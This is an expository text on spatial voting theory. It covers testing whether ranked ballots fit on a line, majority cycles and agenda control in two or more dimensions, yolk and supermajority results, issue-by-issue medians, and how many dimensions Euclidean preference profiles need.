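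The Personality Project's *A Theory of Data* gives an example in which people rank how many children they would like. One person's ranking is 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 0 and another's is 3, 2, 1, 0, 4, 5. Both are single-peaked on the usual order from 0 to 5. The first person prefers 5 to 0 and 2 to 3, so the distance from 3 to 5 must be shorter than the distance from 0 to 2. The second person prefers 0 to 5 and 3 to 2, which requires the opposite, so no spacing of the numbers in their usual order fits both people.

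Knoblauch (2008), in *Recognizing One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles*, distinguishes the two conditions by how voters perceive distance. Single-peakedness lets each voter perceive distances differently, as long as all agree on the order of the alternatives, while a 1-Euclidean profile requires a common perception of distance. That requirement is reasonable for homes and shops along a road, where everyone measures the same kilometres, but it is a much stronger assumption for political parties.

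### Why every profile from a line is single-peaked and single-crossing

Suppose voters and alternatives have positions on a line. For any number *k*, a voter's *k* best alternatives are the *k* closest to the voter, so they form an unbroken stretch. The left-to-right order of the alternatives is therefore an axis that fits every ballot, and the profile is single-peaked.

For any two alternatives, voters on each side of the midpoint prefer the alternative on that side. The preference between the two therefore changes at most once as we move through the voters from left to right, so the profile is also single-crossing.

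With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's ballot is therefore the majority ranking. Van Blokland-Vogelesang credits this result for the line to Coombs and to Goodman, who both published it in 1954, well before Rothstein's more general theorem.

### Why the two properties together are not enough

Chen, Pruhs and Woeginger (2015), in *The one-dimensional Euclidean domain*, give an example of three ballots over six alternatives that are single-peaked and single-crossing, but that no placement of voters and alternatives on a line can produce. With letters for the alternatives, the ballots are cbadef, cdbefa and edcfba. They are single-crossing in that order, and single-peaked only on the axis *a b c d e f* and its mirror image.

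To see why, take two preferences from each ballot:

- The first voter prefers *c* to *b* and *a* to *d*, so this voter must be to the right of the midpoint of *b* and *c* and to the left of the midpoint of *a* and *d*.
- The second voter prefers *f* to *a* and *b* to *e*, so this voter must be between the midpoint of *a* and *f* and the midpoint of *b* and *e*.
- The third voter prefers *e* to *d* and *c* to *f*, so this voter must be between the midpoint of *d* and *e* and the midpoint of *c* and *f*.

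In each case the first midpoint has to be to the left of the second. After doubling both sides, this gives

$$x_b+x_c<x_a+x_d,\qquad x_a+x_f<x_b+x_e,\qquad x_d+x_e<x_c+x_f.$$

Adding the three inequalities puts all six positions on each side, so the sum of the positions would have to be less than itself.

By the first inequality, the gap between *a* and *b* is shorter than the gap between *c* and *d*. By the third, the gap between *c* and *d* is shorter than the gap between *e* and *f*. By the second, the gap between *e* and *f* is shorter than the gap between *a* and *b*. The three inequalities therefore form a cycle and cannot all hold, even though the majority relation has no cycle.

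Coombs had already published an example of a profile that is single-peaked and single-crossing but does not fit on a line, with six alternatives and 16 voters. *Small One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles* proves that the smallest such examples have three voters and six alternatives. With two voters, single-peakedness is enough to guarantee positions on a line. With at most five alternatives, single-peakedness and single-crossing together are enough, which the paper shows by using a computer to generate all such profiles and find positions for each. So deleting any one voter or alternative from an example with three voters and six alternatives leaves a profile that fits on a line.

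### How to find the positions

The test uses the earlier searches for an axis and for an order of the voters, and then solves a set of inequalities:

1. Search for an axis and for a single-crossing order of the voters. If either search fails, stop, because the profile does not fit on a line.
2. If several axes fit, choose one that is compatible with the order of the voters. Whenever the first and last voters disagree about two alternatives, the one that the first voter prefers must be farther left.
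3. For each voter *i* and each two alternatives *a* and *b*, with *a* to the left of *b*, write down $x_i<\tfrac12(x_a+x_b)$ if the voter prefers *a*, and $x_i>\tfrac12(x_a+x_b)$ if the voter prefers *b*. Add $x_a<x_b$ to keep the alternatives in order.
4. Look for numbers that satisfy all the inequalities. If they exist, they are the positions. If not, the profile does not fit on a line.

The third step requires an axis because the condition that a voter is nearer to *a* than to *b* involves absolute values. It becomes a linear inequality only once we know which alternative is on the left.

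The choice in the second step matters because ballots can be single-peaked on an axis even when no positions along it would produce them. The ballots cbad and bcda are both single-peaked on *a b c d*, but on that axis cbad requires the gap between *a* and *b* to be smaller than the gap between *c* and *d*, and bcda requires it to be larger. They are also single-peaked on *a c b d*. If *a*, *c*, *b* and *d* are at 0, 3, 5 and 8 and each voter stands at their favourite, the distances produce exactly these two ballots. The compatibility rule finds this axis by placing *c* to the left of *b*, because the first voter prefers *c* to *b* and the second prefers *b* to *c*.

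Elkind and colleagues report two results by Doignon and Falmagne that make the procedure reliable. The first is that every profile that is both single-peaked and single-crossing has a compatible axis. The second is that if a profile fits on a line, it fits with the alternatives in the order of any compatible axis, so testing one such axis is enough.

Linear programming can solve these inequalities. There are *n* + *m* unknown positions and *n* × *m*(*m* − 1)/2 inequalities about voters' preferences, or 2,070 for 46 voters and ten alternatives. Computer programs usually need a fixed margin instead of a strict inequality, so we can require the two sides to differ by at least 1. This excludes no profile, because stretching the whole line can make every margin at least that large. Knoblauch notes that the simplex method is fast on average but can take exponentially many steps in the worst case,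 and that Khachiyan's method of 1980 always takes polynomial time. With Khachiyan's method, the whole test therefore runs in polynomial time.

Doignon and Falmagne published the first such test in 1994, in the vocabulary of psychology. Economists and computer scientists overlooked it for years, and Knoblauch, and later Elkind and Faliszewski, devised their own tests. Principal component analysis, a common statistical method for placing data in a few dimensions, does not work as a shortcut. Knoblauch points out that the ballots abc and bca fit a line in the order *a b c*, but this method puts *b* and *c* at the same point.

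The ballots bcade, cdbea and decba, which earlier illustrated the search for an axis, pass the test. With *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, the three voters can be placed at 2.5, 4.5 and 6.5. For example, the first voter's distances to *b*, *c*, *a*, *d* and *e* are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 5.5.

### Why no finite list of forbidden patterns is enough

Single-peaked and single-crossing profiles each have a short list of forbidden patterns. Chen and colleagues proved that no finite list is complete for profiles whose voters and alternatives can be placed on a line, so it is not enough to combine the two lists and add the three-voter example, or any finite number of other patterns.

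They constructed an infinite series of profiles, with 4 voters and 8 alternatives, 6 voters and 12 alternatives, and so on. None of them fits on a line, but each fits if any one voter is removed. The construction uses a cycle of gaps similar to the one in the smaller example. Each ballot except the last forces one gap between two alternatives to be shorter than the next, and the last ballot forces the last gap to be shorter than the first. Removing any voter breaks the cycle. The hard part of the proof is finding positions for all the remaining voters, whichever voter is removed.

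These profiles show that no finite list of forbidden patterns is complete. Suppose one were, and its largest pattern had *t* voters. Choose a profile from the series with more than *t* voters. It does not fit on a line, so it must contain a listed pattern, and at least one voter is not part of that pattern. Deleting this voter leaves the pattern intact, so the remaining profile should not fit on a line. But it does, which is a contradiction.

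This means one can't test whether a profile fits on a line by checking every group of, say, ten voters, because all the groups might fit while the whole profile does not. The linear inequalities avoid this problem because they take all the ballots into account at once. If they have no solution, adding some of them together, with some perhaps counted more than once, always produces a contradiction, though this proof may need a large number of voters. In 2022, Elkind and colleagues listed as an open problem whether a fast test could work without linear programming.

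### Why the positions are not measurements

A successful test proves that the ballots could have come from a line, but it does not determine where on the line anyone stands. Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues (2004), in *Ranking Patterns of the Unfolding Model and Arrangements*, show that two placements of the alternatives allow the same set of ballots exactly when the midpoints between pairs of alternatives come in the same order or in reverse order. Moving the alternatives therefore leaves the set of possible ballots unchanged as long as no midpoint passes another. Actual voters may leave many of the zones between midpoints empty, which allows even more freedom in placing the alternatives.

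The ballots bcade, cdbea and decba impose only one condition on the distances, that *d* and *e* are closer together than *a* and *c*. Moving *a* from 0 to −1,000 and the first voter from 2.5 to −497.5, with everything else left in place, gives the same three ballots. On a chart, the first placement would show three evenly spaced voters and the second would show one extremist and two moderates, but the ballots give no reason to prefer either placement.

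Even the order may be uncertain. If all three voters rank a sixth alternative, *f*, last, then *f* could be far to the left or far to the right of everything else.

The distances don't measure the strength of preferences either. In the first placement, the third voter is 0.5 from *d* and 6.5 from *a*, but may hardly care which of them wins. Voters would cast the same ballots whether their satisfaction fell slowly or steeply with distance, and the rate could differ from one voter to another.

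Calculations that treat the positions as measurements can therefore give arbitrary results. In the first placement, the three voters' average position is 4.5, and the alternative closest to it is *c*. In the second, the average is about −162, and the closest alternative is *b*. The middle voter is at 4.5 in both, and *c* remains the Condorcet winner.

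## What majority voting loses with two or more dimensions

On a line, the median voter's favourite beats every other alternative. A second dimension removes this guarantee, even with three voters. In this example, *a* is at (0, 0), *b* is at (6, 0) and *c* is at (3, 5). The table gives squared distances, which rank the alternatives in the same order as distances do.

| Voter's ideal point | To *a* | To *b* | To *c* | Ballot |
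|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 25 | 29 | abc |
| (5, 1) | 26 | 2 | 20 | bca |
| (2, 4) | 20 | 32 | 2 | cab |

These are Condorcet's three ballots, which produce a majority cycle.

The classic theorems about spatial voting treat every point in the space as an alternative. This suits a committee that sets two budgets and can choose almost any point in the plane better than it suits an election with a few fixed candidates. Under this assumption, majority voting has a stable outcome only if some point loses to no other.

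### When a plane still has a majority winner

A *median line* has no more than half the voters on either side of it. With an odd number of voters, there is exactly one in every direction. We can use these lines to find which points beat a given point *x*. Any line through *x* has a median line at right angles to it. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that, on the first line, *x* loses to every point between itself and its mirror image in the median line, and to no point beyond the image. The voters on the median line and on its far side from *x* form a majority, and they are all closer to any point between *x* and its image than to *x*.

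An unbeaten point must therefore lie on every median line. Davis, DeGroot and Hinich showed in 1972 that if such a point exists, the majority always prefers whichever of two alternatives is closer to it, just as a voter whose ideal point is there would.

In 1967 Charles Plott described an electorate in which one point beats every other by majority vote. One voter's ideal point is at the centre, and the others form pairs whose members are on opposite sides of the centre, on a straight line through it. Five voters at (0, 0), (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, −10) meet this condition, and (0, 0) beats every other point. The members of a pair need not be equally far from the centre, so the voter at (10, 0) could move to (50, 0) without changing the winner.

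If the eastern voter moves to (10, 2) instead, (0, 0) loses to (−0.1, 1). The squared distance falls from 104 to 103.01 for the eastern voter, from 100 to 99.01 for the western voter and from 100 to 81.01 for the northern voter. No other point becomes the winner, because the median lines no longer all meet at one point. The horizontal and vertical axes are still median lines and cross at (0, 0), but the line through the western and eastern voters is now a median line too, and it crosses the vertical axis at (0, 1). Moving the eastern voter off the horizontal axis by any amount has the same effect. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, therefore calls a Condorcet winner in the plane extremely unlikely. If several voters share the central point, it is enough that every line through that point has fewer than half the voters on each side, which is a weaker condition.

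With an even number of voters, a point can be unbeaten without beating every other point. If the central voter leaves the original five, (0, 0) ties with (1, 1) by two votes to two. But two majority votes can still lead from (1, 1) to (0, 0), because (1, 0) beats (1, 1) and (0, 0) beats (1, 0), each by three to one. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026) prove in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* that successive majority votes can lead from any point to the unbeaten one. Their theorem holds for any even number of voters from four up if exactly one point is unbeaten, that point is in the interior of the space and is not any voter's ideal point, and no three ideal points are on a line.

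### How an agenda can leave everyone worse off

If every point loses to some other point by majority vote, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), Richard McKelvey proved this for voters who judge points by straight-line distance from their ideal point. His *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to almost all points under much weaker assumptions about preferences.

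Suppose a committee of three sets the budgets for roads and schools. The first member wants no change, the second wants 10 million more for roads, and the third wants 10 million more for schools. Their ideal points are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The current plan, (2, 2), adds 2 million to each budget. The chair, who has no vote, puts three proposals to the committee, each against the winner of the previous vote.

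| Plan | Squared distance from first member | From second | From third | Members who prefer it to the previous plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 8 | 68 | 68 | – |
| (7, 7) | 98 | 58 | 58 | Second and third |
| (−6, 7) | 85 | 305 | 45 | First and third |
| (−6, −6) | 72 | 292 | 292 | First and second |

The committee ends up cutting 6 million from each budget, although all three members prefer the original plan. Each proposal lies just short of the previous plan's mirror image across the line through its two supporters' ideal points, so it is slightly closer to both ideal points than the previous plan was. In a further vote, all three members would choose the original plan, (2, 2), over the last one, so the four plans form a cycle.

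The general proof uses the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. Its radius *r* measures how far the median lines are from all meeting at one point, and is zero if they do. For three voters at the corners of a triangle, the yolk is the triangle's inscribed circle. In the budget example, its radius is about 2.9.

Miller's version of the proof rests on two facts:

- Every median line passes within *r* of the yolk's centre, so reflecting a point in it can move the point at most 2*r* farther from the centre. A point therefore beats every point that is more than 2*r* farther out.
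- If *r* is above zero, every point loses to some point farther out. At least one median line that touches the yolk has the point and the centre on the same side, so reflection in that line moves the point away from the centre.

The chair can therefore keep moving the outcome outwards until it is more than 2*r* farther from the centre than the intended destination, which then wins the next vote.

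Other writers often credit the result to Norman Schofield as well, and *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024) calls it the McKelvey–Schofield Chaos Theorem. Miller objects that Schofield's 1978 theorem is about outcomes that move along a continuous path. In two dimensions, such a path essentially cannot leave the *Pareto set*, the points from which no move would help some voters without hurting others. McKelvey's agendas can leave it because they jump across median lines.

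### Why agenda setters have less power than this suggests

McKelvey's agendas require a chair who knows every voter's preferences and can make any number of proposals, however large the changes. The voters must always choose the point closer to their own ideal, even if the difference is tiny, and must never think ahead.

If the chair has to announce the whole agenda in advance, the members of the budget committee can do better by thinking ahead. They foresee that (−6, 7) would lose the last vote to (−6, −6), while (7, 7) would win it. The third member therefore votes for (7, 7) over (−6, 7), despite preferring (−6, 7). Whichever of (2, 2) and (7, 7) wins the first vote will also win the later ones, so the second and third members vote for (7, 7), and it becomes the final plan.

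Shepsle and Weingast found a general limit of this kind in 1984. A point x *covers* a point y if x beats y and also beats everything y beats. With a fixed agenda and voters who think ahead, the outcome can't be a point that the status quo covers. In the example, (2, 2) covers (−6, −6) because everyone prefers (2, 2), so any majority that prefers (−6, −6) to some third plan also prefers (2, 2) to that plan.

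The *uncovered set* consists of the points that no other point covers. Each of them beats every other point either directly or through one intermediate point. McKelvey showed in 1986 that the set lies within 4*r* of the yolk's centre, and Miller's computer studies suggest that it usually extends only 2*r* to 2.5*r* from the centre. Models of electoral competition and of several other procedures predict that the outcome will be an uncovered point. When it is, a small yolk confines the outcome to a small area.

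The order of voting can limit the chair even more. Under standard parliamentary procedure, the status quo enters the last vote, so only a point that beats it directly can replace it, and the chair gains nothing by making more than one proposal.

A chair who can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote is much more powerful. According to *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), such a chair can almost always obtain their own ideal point, exactly or approximately, if there are at least three dimensions. In two dimensions, this fails whenever the chair's ideal point is outside the smallest convex region that contains all the voters' ideal points.

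Even with voters who never think ahead, it is much easier to move the outcome towards the centre than away from it. Feld and colleagues show that two votes are always enough to reach any point closer to the yolk's centre than the status quo. Each vote can move the outcome at most twice the yolk's radius farther out. In the five-voter example with the eastern voter at (10, 2), the yolk has a radius of about 0.5, so getting from its centre to a point 20 units away takes more than 20 votes. The agenda also has to jump back and forth across the plane. Moving outwards is even harder if a rule limits how far each proposal can be from the status quo. With a yolk of radius 1 and a limit of 6, one vote can move an outcome that is already 30 units from the centre at most 0.2 units farther out, compared with 2 without the limit.

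### Whether the yolk shrinks as voters are added

These limits are strong only if the yolk is small compared with the spread of the voters. Miller and others simulated electorates with ideal points drawn from uniform and normal distributions. With several hundred voters, the yolk's average radius was about a quarter of its value for small groups. In larger electorates, the average radius roughly halved each time the number of voters quadrupled.

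Tovey (2010), in *The almost surely shrinking yolk*, proved that the yolk radius of a random sample of voters tends to zero as the sample grows if the distribution is centred, that is, if every line that divides the population in half passes through one point. A normal distribution is centred, and so is a uniform distribution over a square. A uniform distribution over a triangle is not, so the yolk radius of a sample from it does not tend to zero. In *A critique of distributional analysis in the spatial model* (2010), Tovey also warns against treating a large electorate as an infinite one, since the properties of finite electorates need not approach those of the infinite model.

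Polarisation can keep the yolk large. Miller considers 435 legislators in two clusters, 218 on the left and 217 on the right, which resembles the contemporary US House of Representatives. Most median lines pass through a small area between the clusters, but at least one runs along the inner edge of the larger cluster. The yolk therefore lies against that edge and is much larger than it would be if the legislators were not clustered. If one legislator moved from the left cluster to the right, the yolk would move to the other side of the gap.

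### How large a majority restores stability

Requiring more than a simple majority makes it harder to replace the status quo. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, found the share of voters that guarantees an unbeaten point. In *d* dimensions, a proposal must need the support of more than

$$\frac{d}{d+1}$$

of the voters. This is more than two thirds in the plane, three quarters in three dimensions and ten elevenths in ten.

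For straight-line distances, the guarantee follows from Helly's theorem in geometry. Each group of voters large enough to change the outcome has a region, which is the smallest convex region containing its members' ideal points. Moving a point from outside a group's region to the nearest point in it brings it closer to every member's ideal point, while no move from inside the region can do this. A point is therefore unbeaten exactly when it belongs to all these regions. Each group leaves out less than 1/(*d* + 1) of the voters, so any *d* + 1 groups have a member in common, and their regions share that member's ideal point. By Helly's theorem, if every *d* + 1 of a finite collection of convex regions share a point, then all of them do, so an unbeaten point exists.

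In the plane, a two-thirds requirement is not quite enough to guarantee a stable outcome. Suppose a third of the voters have their ideal point at each corner of a triangle. No point lies on all three sides, so any outcome misses at least one of them. The two groups at the ends of that side both prefer to move the outcome straight towards it, and together they have exactly two thirds of the votes.

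Most electorates do not need such a large majority. In Miller's two arrangements of 435 voters, there is an unbeaten point when a proposal needs 230 votes, or 53%. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, show that under their assumptions no alternative can win 64% of the votes against the average of the voters' ideal points, however many dimensions there are.

The result requires voters to be spread fairly smoothly. It holds if the logarithm of their density is concave, as it is for a normal distribution or a uniform distribution over any convex region. Every line through the average, or every plane in three dimensions, then has at least 1/*e* (about 36.8%) of the voters on each side, so at most 63.2% can prefer another point to the average. For voters spread evenly over a triangle, the largest possible share is five ninths. Three tight clusters of equal size at the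 corners violate the assumption, and two of them together can defeat the average with two thirds of the votes.

The drawback of requiring a larger majority is that it usually leaves many points unbeaten, so the outcome may depend on where the group started and may stay there even after voters' preferences change.

### Voting on one issue at a time

A committee can also reach a stable outcome by voting on each issue separately and combining the medians. In the budget example, the members' preferred increases are 0, 10 and 0 for roads, and 0, 0 and 10 for schools. Both medians are 0, so the committee changes nothing. No proposal to change only one budget can defeat this outcome, but the second and third members both prefer the package (5, 5), which adds 5 million to each budget.

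Feld and Grofman point out that voting issue by issue always finds the overall majority winner if there is one. If there is none, they argue, the procedure will probably keep people from noticing that a majority prefers another package to the one chosen.

The outcome also depends on how the committee defines the issues. It could vote first on the total increase and then on how much more to give roads than schools. The preferred totals are 0, 10 and 10, with a median of 10, and the preferred differences are 0, 10 and −10, with a median of 0. The result is now (5, 5), although nobody's preferences have changed.

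Candidates may still have reason to choose the issue-by-issue median. In *Back to Black*, Martin, Nana Noumi and colleagues (2026) assume that candidates know each voter's ideal point but not how the voter compares other points. In their terms, a position is imprudent if a rival can choose one that is certain to defeat it. With an odd number of voters, every position except the issue-by-issue median is imprudent.

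Issue-by-issue medians are also strategyproof. On each issue, a false report can only leave the median where it was or move it farther from the voter's favourite value. The outcome of an honest report therefore lies between the voter's favourite and the outcome of a false report on every issue, so it is at least as good for the voter. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti studied such rules in 1993 for alternatives that form a grid containing every combination of options. They assumed that a voter prefers point x to point y whenever x lies between y and the voter's favourite on every issue. If every grid point can win, the strategyproof rules are those that decide each issue separately by a rule of the kind Moulin described for a line.

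Bordes, Laffond and Le Breton (2012) prove in *Euclidean Preferences, Option Sets and Strategy Proofness* that when voters judge by straight-line distance in two or more dimensions and every point can win, only a dictatorship prevents groups from gaining by misreporting together. In the budget example, the second and third members could both claim (5, 5) as their ideal point. Together they would move both medians to 5 and get the package they prefer to (0, 0), though neither could do this alone.

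In three or more dimensions, issue-by-issue medians can also produce an outcome that is worse for every voter than some other point. Suppose three voters' ideal points are (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The median on every issue is 0, but all three voters prefer (1, 1, 1), whose squared distance from each ideal point is 6 rather than 9. Bordes and colleagues report a result by Peters, van der Stel and Storcken that no other rule avoids this problem if it is strategyproof, treats voters alike and allows every point to win. In the plane, such rules exist only for an odd number of voters, and they are exactly the ordinary medians along two perpendicular axes, without phantom voters.

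Even individual strategyproofness becomes much harder if a voter's ideal spending on roads can depend on how much goes to schools. Border and Jordan showed in 1983 that when voters may have any quadratic preferences, including those that link issues in this way, the only strategyproof rules under which every point can win are dictatorships.

### Why single-peakedness says little in several dimensions

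Single-peakedness can also be extended to several dimensions, using *d* orderings of the alternatives, one for each axis. An alternative *b* counts as between *a* and *c* only if it is between them on every axis. A ballot is *d-dimensional single-peaked* if it never ranks *b* below both *a* and *c* when *b* is between them. The same *d* axes must fit every ballot in the profile.

Adding axes makes this condition easier to meet, because fewer alternatives are between two others on every axis. Suppose the two axes are *a b c d* and *c a d b*. Among *a*, *b* and *c*, the middle alternative is *b* on the first axis but *a* on the second. The two axes also have different middle alternatives for each of the other three sets of three. No alternative is between two others on both axes, so every possible ballot meets the condition, including those that produce majority cycles.

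Elkind and colleagues prove that every profile fits some choice of *d* axes if the number of alternatives is at most

$$2^{2^{d-1}}.$$

The limit is exactly 4 alternatives in two dimensions, 16 in three and 256 in four. Five alternatives are too many for two dimensions because, on any two axes, some three of them have the same one in the middle on both. A profile with all 120 rankings of the five therefore includes a ballot that breaks the condition, whichever two axes one chooses. With four alternatives, every profile passes the two-dimensional test, so passing it gives no information about the voters.

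An earlier definition by Sui and colleagues (2013) is weaker still, because it applies the condition only when *a* or *c* is the voter's favourite. They found pairs of axes on which 47–65% of the voters in real elections were single-peaked in this sense. Their definition is also not hereditary. Suppose voters cast all 120 ballots that rank *a* first among six alternatives. These ballots fit the axes *a b c d e f* and *a f e d c b*, because no alternative lies between *a* and another alternative on both axes. If *a* withdraws, all 120 rankings of the other five remain, and no two axes fit them.

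On a line, a profile based on distances is always single-peaked in the order of the alternatives' positions. In the plane, such a profile may not be two-dimensional single-peaked when the alternatives' horizontal and vertical orders are used as the two axes. Elkind and colleagues put *a* at (0, 0), *b* at (9, 1) and *c* at (10, 10), so *b* is between the other two on both axes. A voter at (0, 9) has squared distances of 81, 145 and 101 and therefore ranks *b* last, which single-peakedness on these axes rules out. Other axes would fit this one ballot, but in 2022 it was still unknown whether every *d*-Euclidean profile is *d*-dimensional single-peaked on some choice of axes.

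## How many dimensions are enough for every set of ballots

Every profile of up to 16 alternatives is single-peaked in three dimensions. A spatial model, in which voters rank alternatives by distance, can need many more dimensions. Three dimensions can be too few even with only five alternatives and five voters.

In *Euclidean preferences*, Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2007) asked for the smallest *d* such that every profile of *n* voters and *m* alternatives is *d*-Euclidean. A set of ballots of that size can test a spatial model only if the model has fewer than *d* dimensions.

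### Two constructions that always work

The first construction uses *m* − 1 dimensions, however many voters there are. It puts the alternatives at the corners of a *simplex*, which is a line segment for two alternatives, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

The coordinates are simplest with one axis for each alternative. Each alternative $a_j$ has the coordinate 1 on its own axis and 0 on all the others. The coordinates of each of these points add up to 1, and the points with this property form a flat space of *m* − 1 dimensions. The squared distance from a voter at *x* to $a_j$ is

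$$\lVert x-a_j\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+1-2x_j,$$

so the voter is closest to the alternative on whose axis they have the largest coordinate. To produce any ballot, give the alternatives decreasing numbers that add up to 1, from first place to last. For the ballot bca, these could be 1/2 for *b*, 1/3 for *c* and 1/6 for *a*, which puts the voter at (1/6, 1/2, 1/3). Alternatives that a voter ranks as equal get equal numbers.

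Bulteau and Chen (2022), in *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences*, note that three alternatives can be at any three points that do not lie on a line, so the triangle they form need not be equilateral. The perpendicular bisectors of its sides meet at one point and cut the plane into six zones, one for each ranking.

The second construction uses *n* dimensions, one for each voter, however many alternatives there are. An alternative's coordinate on a voter's axis is −1 if that voter ranks it first, −2 if second, and so on. Each voter's own coordinate on their axis is a large positive number *M*.

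The ballots dabc and dcba are not single-peaked on any common axis, so they do not fit on a line, but this construction fits them in the plane. With *M* = 10, it places the voters at (10, 0) and (0, 10).

| Alternative | Position | Squared distance from first voter | Squared distance from second voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (−2, −4) | 160 | 200 |
| *b* | (−3, −3) | 178 | 178 |
| *c* | (−4, −2) | 200 | 160 |
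| *d* | (−1, −1) | 122 | 122 |

Both voters are closest to *d*. The first voter is next closest to *a*, then *b*, then *c*, and the second is next closest to *c*, then *b*, then *a*.

The voters must stand far out because their distances also depend on the other voters' axes. Two voters who both stood at (0, 0), for example, would have the same ballot. Moving one place down a voter's own ballot adds at least 2*M* + 3 to the squared distance, while the other axes together can change it by at most (*n* − 1)(*m*² − 1). The construction is therefore certain to work when 2*M* + 3 > (*n* − 1)(*m*² − 1), which means *M* above 6 for two voters and four alternatives, and above 97.5 for three voters and ten alternatives.

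This model would be useless as a theory of politics because it would have one issue for each voter, and each candidate's position on that issue would be their place on that voter's ballot.

Using whichever construction needs fewer dimensions, we can fit every profile in min(*n*, *m* − 1) dimensions.

### Why fewer dimensions can fail

Condorcet's three ballots generalize to *k* voters and *k* alternatives. Each ballot starts with a different alternative and continues in the same circular order. For *k* = 4, the ballots are abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. According to Elkind and colleagues, Bogomolnaia and Laslier showed that the cyclic profile with *k* voters does not fit in *k* − 2 dimensions.

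For *k* = 3, this means that abc, bca and cab do not fit on a line. We already know this, because no axis fits them, but a different proof also works in higher dimensions. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are at 0, 2 and 5, and write $D_a$, $D_b$ and $D_c$ for a voter's squared distances to them. For a voter at any point *x*,

$$3D_a-5D_b+2D_c=3x^2-5(x-2)^2+2(x-5)^2=30.$$

The terms with *x* cancel, so the total is the same for every voter. A voter at 1 has squared distances of 1, 1 and 16, which give 3 − 5 + 32 = 30. A voter at 4 has 16, 4 and 1, which give 48 − 20 + 2 = 30.

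The cyclic ballots contradict the claim that $3D_a-5D_b+2D_c$ is the same for every voter. A voter with the ballot cab is farther from *b* than from *a* or *c*, so $5D_b$ is larger than $3D_a+2D_c$ and the expression is negative. A voter with the ballot bca is closer to *b* than to *a* or *c*, so the expression is positive. Moving the three alternatives changes the weights 3, −5 and 2, but the same contradiction follows.

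The general proof has the same two steps. Let $a_1,\dots,a_k$ be the positions of *k* alternatives in *k* − 2 dimensions. We need weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$, not all zero, such that

$$\sum_j w_j=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_j w_j a_j=0.$$

The second condition is one equation for each of the *k* − 2 coordinates, so there are *k* − 1 equations in all. With *k* unknown weights, they always have a solution other than zero. For a voter at *x*, the weighted sum of squared distances is then

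$$\sum_j w_j\lVert x-a_j\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2\sum_j w_j-2x\cdot\sum_j w_ja_j+\sum_j w_j\lVert a_j\rVert^2=\sum_j w_j\lVert a_j\rVert^2.$$

The position *x* has dropped out, so this sum is the same for all voters.

The second step is to find one voter for whom the sum is negative and another for whom it is positive. Go round the alternatives in their circular order and keep a running total of the weights, which returns to zero after a full turn. Starting just after the total reaches its lowest point ensures that the new running total never falls below zero. One of the cyclic ballots begins exactly there. Let $W_t$ be the running total after this voter's first *t* alternatives and $D_{(t)}$ the voter's squared distance to the *t*-th. Grouping the terms differently, the weighted sum becomes

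$$-\sum_{t=1}^{k-1}W_t\,\bigl(D_{(t+1)}-D_{(t)}\bigr).$$

Each difference in brackets is positive because distances grow along the ballot. No $W_t$ is negative and at least one is positive, so the weighted sum is negative. For the voter whose ballot begins just after the running total reaches its maximum, no $W_t$ is positive and the weighted sum is positive, which gives the contradiction.

With the weights 3, −5 and 2, the running totals starting from *a* are 3, −2 and 0. The lowest total comes after *b*, which gives the ballot cab, and the highest comes after *a*, which gives bca. These are the two ballots that clashed on the line.

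The simplex construction works for any set of ballots, so the cyclic profile fits in *k* − 1 dimensions, and this is the minimum. The same lower bound holds if we add alternatives at the bottom of the ballots and voters with any ballots. If the larger profile fitted in *k* − 2 dimensions, we could remove the additions and the cyclic profile would fit there too, which is impossible.

### The exact bounds

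For ballots without ties, these results leave only two possibilities. The smallest number of dimensions that is enough for every profile of *n* voters and *m* alternatives lies between

$$\min(n-1,\;m-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min(n,\;m-1).$$

*Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, 2022) states that it is always one or the other, depending on *n* and *m*.

If there are at least as many voters as alternatives, as there usually are in an election, both bounds are *m* − 1. With three candidates, two dimensions are enough for any set of ballots. With five candidates, four dimensions are always enough, but some sets of ballots don't fit in three.

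If there are fewer voters (*n*) than alternatives (*m*), the number of dimensions that is enough for every profile has a lower bound of *n* − 1 and an upper bound of *n*. *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms* (Zeitlin and Coupette, 2026) lists as future work whether min(*n*, *m* − 1) is the best possible bound without ties. For straight-line distance, the cyclic profile settles this when *n* is at least *m*, so the question remains open only for profiles with more alternatives than voters.

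Bogomolnaia and Laslier also showed that the answer is exactly min(*n*, *m* − 1) when voters may rank alternatives as equal. Ties make a profile harder to fit because they require exactly equal distances. Suppose three voters rank four alternatives. The first ranks all four as equal, the second puts *d* first and ranks *a*, *b* and *c* as equal below it, and the third has the ballot abcd. The third ballot requires *a*, *b* and *c* to be at different points. In the plane, at most one point is equally far from three different points, so the first two voters would have to be at the same point, which is impossible because their ballots differ. This profile therefore needs three dimensions, whereas the plane is enough for any three ballots on four alternatives without ties.

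In all these bounds, *n* is the number of different ballots, not voters, because, as Zeitlin and Coupette note, voters with identical rankings can share a point. If ten thousand voters cast only three different ballots among them, three dimensions are enough, even with fifty candidates.

The bounds also describe the worst profile of a given size, not the typical one. With ten candidates, ten voters with cyclic ballots need nine dimensions, while a million voters may have rankings that fit on a line. The bounds do not measure how often varied voters produce such cyclic patterns by chance.

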